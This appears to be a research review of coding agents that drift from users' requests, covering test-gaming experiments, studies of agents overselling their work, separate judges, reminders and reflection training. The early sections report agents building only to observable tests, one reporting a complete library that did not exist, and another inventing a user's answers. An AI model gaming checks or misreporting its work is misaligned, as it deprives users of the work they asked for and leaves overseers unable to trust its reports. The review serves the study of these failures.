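Tests written by someone else aren't affected by the agent's misreading of a request, but the agent may start working to pass the tests instead of doing what was asked. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz studied this in *Building to the Test* (2026), using GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. They gave the agent a working data table built with React, a toolkit for making web pages, and asked it to rebuild the table in Angular, another such toolkit. The result had to be a library, which is code that other developers can use in their own applications. The instructions asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out a single large demo.

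The researchers used 222 tests that operated the table in a web browser. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to call the library. The agents could never read the tests, but in some runs they could execute them and see each test's name and whether it passed.

Each model had three runs at each of three levels of access to the tests. Some agents had no access, some could run the tests but were told to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal", and some could run them without that warning. Ma and colleagues then checked whether four parts of the table (row selection, sorting, column resizing and grid navigation) worked through the library or only through code in the demo.

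| Access to the tests | Opus 4.7: tests passed | Opus 4.7: parts that bypassed the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: parts that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Could run them, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Could run them, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

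Agents without access delivered real libraries but stopped while 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours were still missing or wrong. They had tested individual pieces of code but never tried the table in a browser. One considered a browser test but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

Agents with access nearly always passed everything, but in 7 of the 12 runs the demo did some of the library's work. In some of those runs the library contained the right code but the demo never called it, and in others the library lacked that code. One GPT-5.5 run produced only a demo, in a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library for developers to install and reuse. The agent still reported that it had implemented the table, with sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed.

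Ma and colleagues confirmed that some libraries were doing nothing by disabling the column-resizing code in two that had each passed all 29 resizing tests. Opus 4.7's library then failed 12 of the tests, but GPT-5.5's still passed all 29 because the demo had its own copy of the code.

Only one GPT-5.5 run with access kept the whole library. In that run, the agent never ran the tests, and it scored 161. Opus 4.7 bypassed the library only when the warning was absent, so the warning may have helped, but the two prompts also differed in other ways and each condition had only three runs.

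The instructions clearly stated that the result should be reusable, so this failure is different from misreading an ambiguous request. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness was the program that ran the tests). *Building to the Test* considers whether the agents knew that the tests were only a stand-in for the request or failed to notice the difference. Their planning notes support the first explanation, but their final messages, which described complete libraries that didn't exist, may support the second.

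Ma and colleagues conclude that no agent, unprompted, chose a suitable way to check its work. This is a fair criticism of the agents without access to the 222 browser tests, but an agent that already has those tests has little reason to write more. The experiment also covers only one task and one agent program, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

Better tests could have closed this particular gap. To score the agents that had no access, the researchers wrote their own demos that called each library. If the other agents' tests had run on a demo like that, they would have failed whenever a library was missing. But someone has to notice the gap before they can write such a test, and it wasn't visible in the score.

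### What agents tell their users

An agent may misread its task, pass its tests, and sincerely report success. It may also oversell, telling the user that the work is more complete or better tested than the agent has grounds to believe. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports overselling from personal experience of running agents on long, difficult tasks, but notes that such use makes the problem more common and more visible.

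Researchers looked for overselling in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from their own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. They had a language model, Opus 5, list what the agent told the user in each session and compare each claim with the record. A claim counted as overselling if the record contradicted it, or if the agent said it had confirmed something it never checked. It did not count if the agent admitted the specific gap, for instance by saying "I did not run the tests". Cases were severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

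The researchers refined these rules by reading flagged sessions themselves and having a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe finding. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. In one, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions, and the user then asked where they had come from.

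The 1.8% excludes milder cases. It also excludes most honest misreadings, because the judge checked the agent's claims against the evidence without checking whether its work matched the request. For example, an agent that renamed all six options and accurately said so wouldn't count as overselling.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to the agent, and kept 16,118 such episodes after a second check. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.33% of them, misread what the developer wanted in 26.95%, and reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58%, though an episode could fall into more than one category. More than a quarter of the inaccurate reports also involved a broken instruction, as when an agent claimed to have met a condition that it visibly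 hadn't. Such episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

Agents corrected themselves without being pushed in only 2.99% of the 1,504 episodes where the record showed how the problem was resolved. But Tang and colleagues only counted problems that a developer had objected to, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes. The data leave out misreadings that an agent fixed before anyone complained, as well as those that developers missed or quietly repaired. Over a quarter of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, so this study isn't fully independent of the overselling study.

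### Giving the decision to a separate judge

Park suggests having a separate model work out the requirements or look for cases that would prove the agent wrong, but Turing didn't test these ideas. Anthropic describes a working system of this kind in an engineering post about building whole applications with Claude. Agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in matters of taste such as design. A separate evaluator also tended to be generous, but its developer found it much easier to make it sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

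The system has three agents. A planner turns the user's short prompt into a full specification, a generator builds the application in stages, and an evaluator tests it. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree on a "sprint contract", which sets out what the finished work should do and how to test it. One stage had 27 criteria. Once a stage is built, the evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and sends back a list of faults. Unlike the advisers that step in during a run, this evaluator can fail a finished piece of work.

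Anthropic's developer compared this system with a single agent. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 and received the same one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games. The single agent's tool looked reasonable, but games made with it didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. Each system was run once, and the larger one also had a planner and much more computing time, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

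In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but then reasoned that it should approve the application anyway. The developer read its logs and rewrote its instructions over several rounds, but the evaluator still missed some bugs. With the newer Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably, though it still helped with harder ones.

In Claude Code, the user can type `/goal` followed by a condition, and the agent keeps working until the condition holds, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. A small, fast model checks the condition after each turn, so the model doing the work doesn't decide when it is finished. The goal also ends if the checking model judges it impossible, or if an error occurs that the user must fix.

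Because the user writes the condition, it doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the task. But according to daily.dev, a news site for developers, the checking model reads only the record of the conversation, so it can judge only what the agent has shown there. It can compare the agent's claim that every test passed with the test results, if the record includes them, but it can't open the application to see whether a button works.

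### Why the judge needs the original request

A separate judge can repeat the agent's mistake if it receives the agent's version of the task. In the renaming example, suppose the agent describes the goal to the judge as making six options consistent. The judge could inspect every file, confirm that all six names now include a unit, and approve the work. It would have no basis for rejecting the five extra changes unless it also received the user's instruction to "change nothing else".

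In Anthropic's game maker, the specification went well beyond the user's request. The user asked for a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the small images that make up a game), behaviours for the game's characters and a way to test the game. The planner turned this into 16 features, including sound effects, an AI tool for drawing sprites and links for sharing finished games, because the developer had told it to be ambitious and add AI features. The evaluator's job was to keep the application in line with the specification, so it could report a missing sharing link as a fault even though the user never asked for one. A judge with only the specification couldn't tell which features the planner had added.

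A completion condition can leave out part of the request too, even when the user writes it. "All tests pass" is a natural condition for the renaming job, but the agent could make all six renames, update the tests and still meet it. A better condition would require the tests to pass and `timeout` to be the only renamed option, but it still wouldn't rule out the reworded help text for `delay`. It is probably safest to give the judge the user's full request along with the condition, and the actual file changes, not just the agent's account of them.

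Even this would not catch every misreading. In one of the episodes that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer who wanted controls for moving between pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. The request could have meant either. In 44.1% of the episodes where an agent misread what the developer wanted, the instructions had left out something important. A judge reading the same instructions could make the same guess as the agent, and only the developer could say which reading was right.

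## What makes a reflection step return to the original request?

An agent reviewing its own work needs to see the user's original request as much as a separate judge does, but seeing it isn't always enough. In a rerun of Reflexion, an agent had the correct description of `double_the_difference` in its prompt and still rewrote the function to fit a specification it had invented. Researchers have since tried asking agents to compare their situation with the goal, sending them reminders, checking their plans before they act, keeping their commitments in ordinary code, and training them to reflect. Most tests of these methods measure task success rather than whether the agent stayed on the task it was given.

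When one of these designs improves an agent's results, the cause may be seeing the request again, new evidence, or just extra computation (more text or more model calls). In the renaming example, a developer could separate these explanations by sending a different message to each of four copies of the agent before they finish. One copy gets "check your work", another the user's exact request, another a list of its edits, and another both the request and the list. If the copy told only to check its work restores the help text for `delay` as often as the others do, the extra computation was enough. The studies below ran at most part of this comparison.

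### Comparing the situation with the goal

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) changed the instruction in the ReAct method. Their ReAct agent had to think about its current condition and plan its future actions, while their ReflAct agent had to reflect on its state "in relation to the task goal" before each action. They also rewrote the worked example in the prompt to match. In the old example, an agent looking for a spray bottle notes that it has found one and should take it. In the new one, the agent notes where it is, what it has found, and that this brings it closer to placing the bottle on the toilet.

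They made this change because they had found that an agent's latest thought strongly affects what it does next. In a task that involved heating an apple, they gave Llama-3.1-8B different thoughts at the same point in the run, and the wrong thoughts made wrong actions more likely. They also measured the entropy of the model's choices across 134 tasks:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability the model gives to action a, and H is zero when the model is certain. H averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithm is natural, 1.23 is roughly the value for an even choice among three or four actions, and 0.30 is the value when one action gets 93% of the probability and two others split the rest. Thinking made the model more certain, whether or not the thought was right. This may be how the renaming agent goes wrong, because once it has written that the goal is consistency,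 renaming the next option is the obvious step.

The table shows the share of tasks solved with ReAct, followed by the share solved with ReflAct. ScienceWorld consists of simulated school science experiments, and Jericho is a set of 20 text adventure games.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 93.3% | 55.9% → 57.8% | 20% → 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.0% → 66.4% | 37.0% → 37.0% | 15% → 20% |
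| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3% → 83.6% | 53.1% → 58.8% | 10% → 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% → 60.5% | 27.5% → 33.2% | 0% → 10% |

Kim and colleagues report an average improvement over ReAct of 36.4% on ALFWorld. But this is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from the smallest model, which more than doubled its score. The average absolute gain is 13.8 percentage points. The Jericho gains are only one to three games each.

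After three rounds of Reflexion, the ReAct agents still scored lower on ALFWorld and Jericho than the ReflAct agents did on their first attempt. Adding Reflexion to the GPT-4o ReflAct agent raised its ALFWorld score from 93.3% to 94.8%, a gain of two tasks.

A further test on ALFWorld with Llama-3.1-8B helps show where the gain came from. ReAct solved 29.1% of the tasks and ReflAct solved 60.5%. An agent that only restated the goal before each action solved 20.9%, one that stated only its current situation solved 28.4%, and one that stated both solved 29.9%. Stating both and then reasoning about the next action raised this to 39.6%. The useful part of ReflAct seems to be relating the situation to the goal, since neither repeating the goal nor writing more text explains most of the gain, and the agent received no new evidence. However, the researchers tested this only on the model that had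 gained most, and the rewritten example may also have helped by showing the model how to track its location and what it was holding.

One Jericho game shows why naming the goal may not be enough. The player has to swim and needs something to breathe through. The ReAct agent wrote that it needed a breathing tool, concluded that it should take the shovel it had found, and kept digging with it. Like Qwen3-235B with its unsold stocks, it stated its goal correctly but failed to apply it. The ReflAct agent noted that it had nothing to breathe with and later found a snorkel.

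However, ReflAct has the agent describe the goal in its own words at each step and doesn't require it to quote the task. This is fairly safe when the whole task is "put some spraybottle on toilet". But the renaming agent could follow the same instruction and still compare its work with its own wording, "make the options consistent", every time.

### Reminding the model of its goal

A program can restate the original goal instead of relying on the agent's paraphrase. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested such reminders in τ-bench, a benchmark where a customer-service agent deals with a simulated customer. They studied the model playing the customer, not the agent. In some runs, they restated the customer's goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a direct flight, at turns 4 and 7.

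They measured drift by comparing the model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and conversation:

D = Σ q(y) log(q(y) ÷ p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability the tested model gives a continuation y, and p(y) is the probability GPT-4.1 gives it. D is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Another model, o1, rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and character.

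| Model | Divergence without reminders → with | Rating without reminders → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 2.69 → 3.42 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 2.86 → 3.38 |

Reminders helped all three models on both measures. The ratings are easier to interpret than the divergence from GPT-4.1, because a model can phrase things differently and still pursue its goal. The 8B Llama model diverged less from GPT-4.1 than the 70B one did, so divergence probably reflects more than loss of the goal.

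Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. They fit the change in divergence from one turn to the next as

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t

If b is negative, a high divergence D tends to fall on the next turn. The expected change is zero when D is −a/b, which the paper calls the equilibrium. The estimates apparently come from a separate exercise in which a model rewrote a passage over eight turns. The model had to keep to three bullet points, a formal tone and a word limit while receiving new requests to be more conversational.

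They describe a consistent fall in the equilibrium with reminders, but in their figures it fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. The fits are also weak evidence that anything pulls a model back. Several have a slope close to −1, which random variation around a fixed average would produce. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, so under their equation each swing away from the equilibrium would be 1.44 times as large as the last, and the divergence would never settle. It is safer to conclude only that drift didn't keep building up within these short conversations.

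The experiment didn't compare the reminders with a neutral message, so it can't show whether the models needed to be reminded of the goal or would have improved after any interruption that told them to take care.

In the rewriting exercise, the researchers could treat requests for a conversational tone as distractions because the original rules were mandatory. In ordinary use, a later message from the user may change the task, and a reminder that repeats only the first message could return the agent to instructions the user has dropped.

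### Reminders that name what has changed

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated personalities, comes closer to separating the effect of a reminder's content from the effect of the interruption. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. The same models rated 18 symptoms every four turns, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the character's symptoms gradually faded.

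The study is useful because it compares several kinds of message, although it measures persona drift, which differs from task drift. A student persona that sounds less distracted late in a conversation hasn't broken an instruction in the way an agent does when it renames five extra options. The conversation also produces no finished work to compare with a request.

| Message to the model | When it came | Average final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
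|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 7.6 | None |
| Two-sentence reminder | Three fixed times | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When the score had shifted | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description of the character | Three fixed times | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description of the character | When the score had shifted | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviour | When the score had shifted | 18.9 | 87% |

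All five interventions slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The two-sentence reminder told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt, but didn't repeat any of it. Repeating the full description worked slightly better. Both messages interrupted the conversation in the same way, which suggests that seeing the words again helped. But the difference was only 0.28 points per checkpoint, and it wasn't statistically significant when Leins and colleagues analysed the strong and moderate versions of the character separately. For agents, this weakly supports pasting in the user's request instead of writing "stay on task".

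Monitoring the score to decide when to send a message had no consistent advantage over sending messages at fixed times. The monitored conversations usually received more messages because the scores shifted so often. LivePlan's advantage over a fixed schedule may not have come from its timing either.

Monitoring helped much more when it shaped the message's content. In the last condition in the table, a separate model read the character description, the last four messages and a comparison of current and target scores for each symptom, then wrote two to four sentences about what to change. In the renaming case, a model in this role might write that the user ruled out other changes and that the help text for `delay` is different.

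This condition had several advantages, including a second model, recent evidence and more specific advice, so the 87% can't be credited to any one of them. The advice was also based on the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so the model may have matched those symptoms more closely without playing the character better.

The target scores are a more serious problem for anyone copying the design. They came from the model's own behaviour in the first four turns, not from the written description, so a model that started with a poor portrayal would be steered back to it. A monitor that used the renaming agent's first plan as its target could likewise hold the agent to all six renames.

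Each message was also visible for only one reply before the program removed it. When messages with the full description were sent at fixed times, the average score fell by 5.19 points over intervals without a message and rose by 0.82 over intervals with one. Part of that difference comes from the steep decline before the first message, but the results suggest that one reminder near the start of a long run may not help much.

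### Criticising the plan before the agent acts

Reminders during a run may come after the damage. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, therefore have the agent's plan reviewed before any action. Their design works as follows:

1. The agent writes a plan.
2. A reviewer, which is a separate call to the same model, reads the task, the plan, the available tools and a summary of earlier actions.
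3. The reviewer compares the plan with a short list of common planning errors and flags at most two critical ones.
4. If it flags an error, it rewrites the plan with the help of past successes and failures.
5. The agent carries out the plan, and can ask for a new one if it gets stuck.
6. Any new plan goes through the same review.

To build the list, Wang and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 100 questions and kept the 32 on which it succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Gemini 3 Pro compared the successful and failed runs and wrote 68 diagnoses, which the researchers reduced to three errors with the model's help. The first two are relying on an unsuitable tool and reading sources too superficially. The third, failing to check an answer against every condition in the task, is the closest to losing track of a request. One question asked about an actor who was in *Sleepy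 Hollow* and the final six Harry Potter films. In a failed run, the agent chose Richard Griffiths, who was in *Sleepy Hollow* but only some of those six films. In a successful run, it checked and chose Michael Gambon.

They tested the design on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web, using files and reasoning through several steps. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1.

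| Version of the agent | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 76 (46.1%) |
| With Reflexion | 82 (49.7%) |
| With Self-Refine | 82 (49.7%) |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 83 (50.3%) |
| PreFlect without replanning | 85 (51.5%) |
| Full PreFlect | 96 (58.2%) |

Without the list, the reviewer still saw the user's task and the agent still received an extra round of criticism, but the agent answered only seven more questions than the basic agent. The list accounted for the other 13 in the full system's gain. The gain therefore depended more on experience from earlier runs, which a stronger model had turned into advice, than on rereading the task or using more computation. Running the full system on all 165 questions cost $54.48, only about 18% more than the basic agent.

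Each version answered each question once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. PreFlect also had an advantage on GAIA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 50.3% to 59.4%. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, PreFlect had a smaller lead with GPT-4.1, answering 83 correctly compared with 79 for Reflexion. With Gemini, it tied with Self-Refine at 81.

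The comparison still doesn't include an agent whose planner has the list from the start. Huang and colleagues found that much of Self-Refine's gain on constrained generation disappeared once the first prompt described the task fully. The same might happen here, since an agent already instructed to check every condition may not need a reviewer's reminder.

The reviewer found a critical error in 74.4% of the plans, and about 65% of those errors were failures to check conditions. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that plans often lose important details. That may be true, but their prompt calls the reviewer "hyper-vigilant" and lists three errors to look for, and nobody checked how many of the flagged plans would have failed.

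Under the same prompt, if the agent seems to have tried everything, the reviewer should be lenient towards plans that "may contradict the constraints", such as searching more broadly than the question allows. This is reasonable when the alternative is giving no answer, but it could be harmful in other work. A coding agent under the same rule could decide, after enough failed tests, that an instruction to "change nothing else" no longer applied.

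### Keeping commitments outside the model's text

An agent can't reword a commitment if an ordinary program stores it and controls any changes. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* tests a strict version of this idea. The language model proposes goals, hypotheses and experiments in a fixed format, and the program decides which to accept. The program accepts a rule about the environment only if the model recorded a prediction before acting and the prediction came true. It also turns accepted goals into a plan, which the model consults when it acts. A task ends only when the program finds the required event in its log, even if the model has already reported that the task is done.

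The system is designed around the paper's distinction between commitment drift and binding drift. One part stores the plan so that the agent can't lose it, and another repeats every active goal next to the objects it concerns, in the same place in each prompt. The researcher turned off each part separately while the agent played a game from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover.

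The agent's abandonment score was 0.00 with the stored plan and 1.00 without it, while errors about which object to act on stayed at zero. This difference is much less decisive than it looks because of how the paper measures abandonment. When the plan store was off, the program still worked out the plan that the full system would have adopted, but hid it from the agent. The agent then scored 1.00 for abandoning a plan it had never seen. A fairer test would show both agents the plan at the start and have the program store it for only one of them.

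The evidence is also thin. Each version had three runs, and only two of the three without the store produced a score. The paper reports that no agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs, and it accepts that this rules out any claim that the system improves performance. The result therefore concerns plan adherence, and there is no sign that following the plan was useful.

Extra computation can't explain the agent's consistency, because the full system used 15% as many model calls and 38% as many tokens as the bare model.

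Switching off the repeated goals did not change either score. The program worked out which object each click had hit, so the model had little chance to confuse the objects. But the goals may have helped at an earlier stage. The agent formed hypotheses about the effects of its actions in all three runs of the full system and in none of the four runs with both parts switched off.

A store like this protects whatever goes into it. In these games, the plan came from the model's own proposals, so a program could just as reliably enforce a plan to make all six options consistent. To help with the renaming job, the store would have to hold the user's sentence, and the program would have to compare that sentence with evidence such as a list of changed lines. Dixit and colleagues' program for extracting failed actions supplied similar evidence, but it covered commands that hadn't worked rather than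 edits the user had ruled out.

### Training agents to reflect

Unlike the designs so far, which change what the model reads, training changes the model itself, so that it might notice a mistake without a special prompt. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to recover from faulty tools and respond to users' corrections. They argue that in methods such as Reflexion, the model that failed also writes the criticism, so it seldom questions tool output that looks normal but is wrong.

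They built 557 simulated environments based on real online tools and made the tools fail in ways they had observed in practice, such as timing out. Nine models attempted the tasks. By comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, an analysing model produced 1,170 lessons about how to recover. The researchers then used the lessons to create three kinds of training example:

- **Recovering partway through.** The program returns the environment to the point just before the first mistake, and the model continues with the lesson in view.
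- **Starting again.** The model restarts the whole task with the lesson in view, in case the original plan was wrong.
- **Responding to a user.** A simulated user turns the lesson into a correction in everyday language, and the model continues from there.

They kept only the attempts that then succeeded. In the first two kinds, they removed the lesson from the stored example so the model learned to recover without being shown how. They kept the user's correction because a real agent would be able to read it. In a final stage, they trained the model with reinforcement learning in environments where some tools failed. They rewarded success and also scored the model's actions with and without the relevant lesson in view, to give the model more detailed feedback than a pass or fail.

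The trained model scored 58.6 on average across five tool-use benchmarks and 29.1 on AgentNoiseBench, which tests agents in unreliable conditions. Dong and colleagues report that it outperformed strong existing methods for training agents to reflect. These scores measure the effect of the whole method, including a great deal of practice with broken tools, so they can't show how much the model gained from learning to reflect.

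The examples with user corrections are the most relevant to task adherence, because a correction can give evidence of what the user wanted that rereading the request would not. But the simulated corrections came from lessons about how to complete the task, not from a user's unstated preferences. Training on successful attempts could also reward overreach if the success check covered only the requested result, because an agent that made the requested change and several unrequested ones would pass.

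In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method. Their agent, Qwen3.5-4B, tries to resolve a software issue, then writes an explanation of what happened, using the record of the run and any test feedback. They train the model to predict the words of this explanation, but not the actions it took. In later attempts, the agent gets no stored lesson and has no separate reflection step.

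After 20 rounds of training, the model solved 49.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. On SWE-bench Pro, its score rose from 23.9% to 29.0%, though the paper's abstract gives the final score as 26.8%. A standard form of reinforcement learning reached 48.0% on Verified and 25.3% on Pro after 40 rounds. The gain over the untrained model must come from training, because the trained agent had no extra look at the request and no extra model call during the task. The comparison doesn't show which parts of the explanations mattered.

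The method seems to have taught the model something about which steps were correct. Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label steps in earlier runs as correct or incorrect, then checked which ones the model had become more likely to take after training. It had become more likely to take 32.4% of the correct steps and 21.2% of the incorrect ones. With reinforcement learning, the figures were almost equal, at 44.1% and 45.3%.

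The researchers could also influence the agent's later behaviour by changing what it explained. In one version, after a successful attempt, the model had to describe how it could have solved the task more directly. It then used 13.1% fewer turns on later tasks than the model with the ordinary prompt, although nothing in the training explicitly penalised long runs. A developer could use the same approach to test whether training an agent to explain which of its changes the user hadn't asked for leads to fewer such changes. The explanations would need to quote the original request, because otherwise the model might learn to defend its own reading of it.
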